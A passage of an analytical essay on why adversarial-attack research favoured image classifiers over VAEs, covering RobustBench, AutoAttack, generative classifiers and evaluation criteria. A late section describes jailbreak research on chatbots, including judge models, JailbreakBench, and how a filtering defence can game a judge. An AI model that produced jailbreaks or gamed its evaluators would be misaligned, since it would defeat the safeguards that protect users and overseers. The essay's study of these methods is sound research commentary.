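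A VAE could have a similar score, such as the share of images whose reconstruction moves by less than a distance r. Researchers would then have to agree on r as well as on the perturbation limit, but r has no natural value. The r-robustness studies used both 4 and 8 on MNIST. VAEs therefore lack a criterion partly because researchers have not agreed on one, and a widely used benchmark could have brought about that agreement.

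### The head start

Classifier research also began earlier. By 2004, people were already trying to get spam past filters, which are classifiers. The first attacks on deep networks, in 2013, targeted image classifiers, and the first published attack on a VAE came three years later. This head start may have contributed to the imbalance, but no VAE researcher gives it as the reason.

Early work on VAEs relied heavily on classifier research. The latent attack adapts a 2015 method by Sabour and colleagues that changes an image until a classifier's internal values match those of a different image. Kos and colleagues also attached a classifier to the VAE's latent code because this turned their task back into a "previously solved problem", though the resulting attack was their least effective.

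Classifiers' head start can explain why there was little research on VAE robustness in 2016. But the gap was still there in 2021, so something must have kept attracting researchers to classifiers.

### Shared benchmarks

One candidate is the set of tools that made it easy to publish and compare work on classifiers. Croce and colleagues created RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, which had more than 120 entries by 2021. They also let researchers download over 80 of the models. The ranking uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in a fixed order:

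1. a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size
2. the same method with a different loss
3. an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label
4. Square Attack, which needs only the classifier's outputs and no gradients

When researchers test a classifier with a series of attacks, they run each attack only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. If the first breaks 400 of 1,000 images and the second breaks 50 of the remaining 600, robust accuracy is at most 55%, and the third attack has only 550 images left. This shortcut works because an attack on a classifier either succeeds or fails. With a VAE, a second attack could further damage a reconstruction that the first had already damaged, so a researcher would have to run every attack on every image.

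AutoAttack catches many exaggerated claims. The designers of one classifier reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%. Square Attack caused much of the drop, which is a warning sign, because an attack without gradients should normally be weaker than one with them. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now issues a warning when it detects this pattern.

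VAE research had a comparable case in the DRAW model, which looked almost immune to latent attacks but not to output attacks. However, researchers had no shared test to catch the same problem in later papers.

Benchmarks probably drew more people to classifiers, though this too is an inference. A researcher can compare a new classifier defence with dozens of others almost immediately, but has to choose the models, attacks and measures when testing a new VAE defence. *VanillaBench* (2026), which adds undefended classifiers for comparison, calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness.

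Benchmarks may have reinforced the focus on classifiers, but the dates suggest that they did not start it. RobustBench appeared in 2020, after VAE researchers had noticed the imbalance. Two earlier competitions, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2017 and 2018, could have had some effect, but they also came after Tabacof and colleagues' remark.

Croce and colleagues started with classification and named image segmentation, image retrieval, language processing and malware detection as possible extensions, each of which would need specialist knowledge. They didn't list reconstruction or image generation.

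### The missing victim

Kos and colleagues thought that work on attacking generative models needed both a successful attack and a plausible reason to carry it out, and they offered the kitten scenario as the reason. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues imagined a contract that changes into a different one during transmission, and they expected attacks on autoencoders to get more attention as people adopted autoencoders for compression. Neither group had an example of a real attacker. This may plausibly have discouraged other researchers, but neither group says that it did.

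Classifier research had a similar problem, though. According to *Ares* (2022), a framework for simulating contests between attackers and defenders, the usual threat model doesn't motivate practitioners. The paper cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but regarded the subject as "futuristic". Researchers had published thousands of papers on adversarial examples by then, so they evidently didn't need to convince industry first.

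Researchers also had scientific reasons to study classifiers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes measuring how far machines are from human abilities among the motives for defence research, alongside protecting against real attackers. A classifier can beat people on ordinary images and then do no better than random guessing on slightly altered ones. VAEs have no equivalent comparison, because people don't normally reconstruct pictures from a list of 20 numbers.

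Later work on image protection suggests that having a purpose matters. PhotoGuard, AdvDM, Glaze and Mist all appeared in 2023, once photographers and artists had a reason to disrupt an image generator's encoder. But Stable Diffusion also gave researchers a common model to test, so the new purpose may not have been the only cause.

### Resistance and cost

The first studies found VAEs hard to fool, which could have discouraged further work. Attackers may have expected unimpressive results, and defenders may have seen little need for a defence. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues describe the attacks as "hard to perform", which gives this explanation some direct support.

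The finding does not seem to have stopped people who had another reason to work on the problem. The Glaze team expected an image generator's encoder to be hard to attack but designed a perturbation for it anyway. Willetts and colleagues cited the same early papers as evidence that VAEs are vulnerable and need defending.

Computing time is a weaker explanation, at least for small VAEs. Output attacks are slow, but Kos and colleagues' latent attack was faster than their attack on an attached classifier, so a practical attack on VAEs existed from the beginning. Computing time matters more for attacks on the final output of a diffusion model. For small VAEs, most of the extra time goes to repeating the attack at many perturbation sizes, which is necessary because there is no success criterion.

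### Generative models as defences for classifiers

Robustness research did use generative models, but often to protect a classifier. Tabacof and colleagues noted that autoencoders first entered the literature on adversarial images in this role. In 2014, Gu and Rigazio used autoencoders to clean up images before classifying them. This improved resistance in some cases, but small perturbations could still fool the system.

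Defense-GAN, from 2018, uses a GAN to protect a classifier and runs an optimisation every time it processes an image. Ordinary gradient attacks struggle with such a loop, which can make the defence look stronger than it is. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude three kinds of classifier from RobustBench:

- those whose gradients are zero, for instance because they round their inputs
- those that make random choices
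- those that run an optimisation for each input, such as Defense-GAN

They argue that defences with these features but no mathematical guarantee often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They also cite work from 2020 in which Tramèr and colleagues used new adaptive attacks to break many recent defences of various kinds, including some whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks.

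The excluded features are common in generative models. A VAE samples its code, a VQ-VAE rounds its code to the nearest codeword, and the HMC correction runs a long search for each image. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that their rules could bias the ranking, and say they will relax the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test. Until then, testing a defence based on a generative model often requires an adaptive attack designed for that defence, which takes time and expertise.

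Researchers have also used generative models as classifiers in their own right. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each label given the image, p(y|x). A generative classifier estimates how probable the image would be under each label, p(x|y), and applies Bayes' theorem:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / sum of p(x|y′) · p(y′) over all labels y′

Suppose an image has a log-likelihood of −100 as a 7 and −103 as a 1, the two digits are equally common, and every other digit is far less likely. The image is then e³ ≈ 20 times as probable under the label 7 as under the label 1, so the classifier gives 7 a probability of about 95%. An attacker only has to close the gap of 3 between the two log-likelihoods to change the classifier's answer.

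In *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) trace work on the robustness of generative classifiers. In 2019, Schott and colleagues built one from VAEs and found it more robust than ordinary classifiers on MNIST. Li and colleagues reported supporting results the same year. Later versions used normalising flows and then diffusion models. In 2024, one group obtained certified robustness for a diffusion-based classifier, a guarantee that doesn't depend on the choice of attack.

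The main drawback of using a generative model as a classifier is that it has to evaluate the image once for every possible label. Diffusion models need even more computation because they estimate each likelihood from many noisy samples. One method takes 25 samples for every label and then 250 for each of the five best candidates. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, that comes to about 26,000 runs of the network per image. An attack that repeated the full procedure at each of 100 steps would need about 2.6 million runs, so thorough robustness testing also takes a lot of computation.

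Chen and colleagues reduced the computation required for generative classification by using a VAR model, an image generator that produces a picture as a series of token grids, from coarse to fine. On 100 ImageNet categories, their classifier needed 89 times less computation than a diffusion-based one and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. However, it didn't have the same robustness to unfamiliar kinds of images that others had reported for diffusion classifiers, so one generative classifier may not share the advantages of another.

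The tokens were also unstable. Adding a little random noise to the encoder's output changed 69% of them, although the decoded picture looked almost the same. Combining the likelihoods of several noisy copies dealt with this instability and made the labels more accurate.

In all of these projects, researchers judge the generative model by the classifier's final label, which can hide what happened to the image. The defence counts as a success if a VAE turns an attacked 7 into a badly distorted 7 that the classifier still reads correctly, and as a failure if the VAE produces a clean 7 that the classifier misreads. Researchers therefore learn about classifiers from this work, but little about whether an attacker can control a reconstruction.

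### Attacks on language models

Chatbots are generative models too, and attacks on them are now a major research subject. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a shift in the field from classifiers to large language models and other generative models. Robey's (2024) dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, makes the same shift, beginning with perturbed images and ending with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot produce content it should refuse.

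A chatbot's answer has no correct label, so researchers needed another way to decide whether a jailbreak had worked. In early studies, they searched the answer for certain phrases. Most now use a second language model, called a judge, to label the answer as harmful or not. This gives each answer a yes-or-no result, as in research on classifiers, and the attack's success rate is the share of answers labeled harmful.

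Benchmarks followed, including JailbreakBench, which Robey helped to create. It contains 100 kinds of harmful request in ten categories and uses the language model Llama-3-70B as its judge. At least five of its creators, including Croce and Andriushchenko, had also worked on RobustBench.

A judge is less reliable than a check for a wrong label. Rando and colleagues report that many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the content is harmless. Judges can also be attacked. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers as the judge.

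Even a modest error rate can distort the results. Suppose 5 of 100 answers are harmful, and the judge flags all 5 but also 10% of the harmless ones. The attack will appear to have succeeded 14 or 15 times, nearly three times the true number. Robey measured such errors by comparing six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and answers. Kos and colleagues had used their classifier in much the same way to label a VAE's reconstructions, and it also gave misleading results for some targets.

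In other respects, an attack on a VAE has more in common with an attack on a classifier:

| | Image classifier | VAE | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may change | Pixels, within a limit | Pixels, within a limit | Any part of the prompt, and sometimes the model's weights |
| What counts as success | A wrong label | Damage to the reconstruction, which is a matter of degree | A harmful answer, usually according to a judge |
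| How researchers find strong attacks | Gradients | Gradients | Often human experts, because gradients work poorly on text |

An attack on a VAE counts only if the altered input still looks like the original. A jailbreak prompt doesn't need to resemble an innocent one, because the goal is to get harmful output, such as instructions for building a weapon, that is unacceptable whatever the prompt was.

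Rando and colleagues conclude that problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones with classifiers, and warn that another decade of work may bring little progress. They also discuss the opposing view that the field has moved from artificial problems to real ones. They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding concentrate on narrow, formally defined problems. Attacks on a VAE's reconstructions would be a reasonable choice, since the attacker's limits are clear and gradients are available.

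Because jailbreak research has grown, generative models in general are therefore no longer neglected, but VAEs and generative models of images still receive little attention. Chen and colleagues still describe generative image classifiers as relatively underexplored, even though research on them is closer to mainstream robustness work than research on attacking reconstructions is.

### Which explanations carry the most weight?

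The rise of jailbreak research is evidence against two of the explanations, the lack of a clear success criterion and the difficulty of finding strong attacks. Jailbreak research has both problems, since harm has no formal definition and strong attacks are hard to find, but researchers studied jailbreaks anyway. They adopted an imperfect judge and built benchmarks around it. VAE researchers could have settled on an imperfect threshold for r in the same way, so the missing criterion can't be the whole explanation.

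Jailbreak research addressed an obvious harm in a product that many people use. Image protection also had a clear purpose, and several research groups took it up within a year. Given these two cases, the lack of a plausible victim seems a more important reason for the neglect of VAEs than it would from the classifier literature alone.

But practical importance can't explain why so many researchers worked on classifiers before companies took the threat seriously. The label probably mattered more then, because it made experiments easy to run and compare, and the failures were dramatic. A research subject may attract many people if it is either easy to score or clearly important in practice, and for most of this period attacks on VAEs were neither. The classifiers' head start and benchmarks probably then widened the gap, while early resistance and the computation required probably mattered less.

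Another possible explanation is that fewer people have worked with VAEs than with classifiers. If the share of papers that study robustness is the same for both, VAEs haven't been neglected relative to their use. Someone could help settle this by sorting the entries in Carlini's list by the kind of model attacked and comparing the counts with the total number of papers on each kind.
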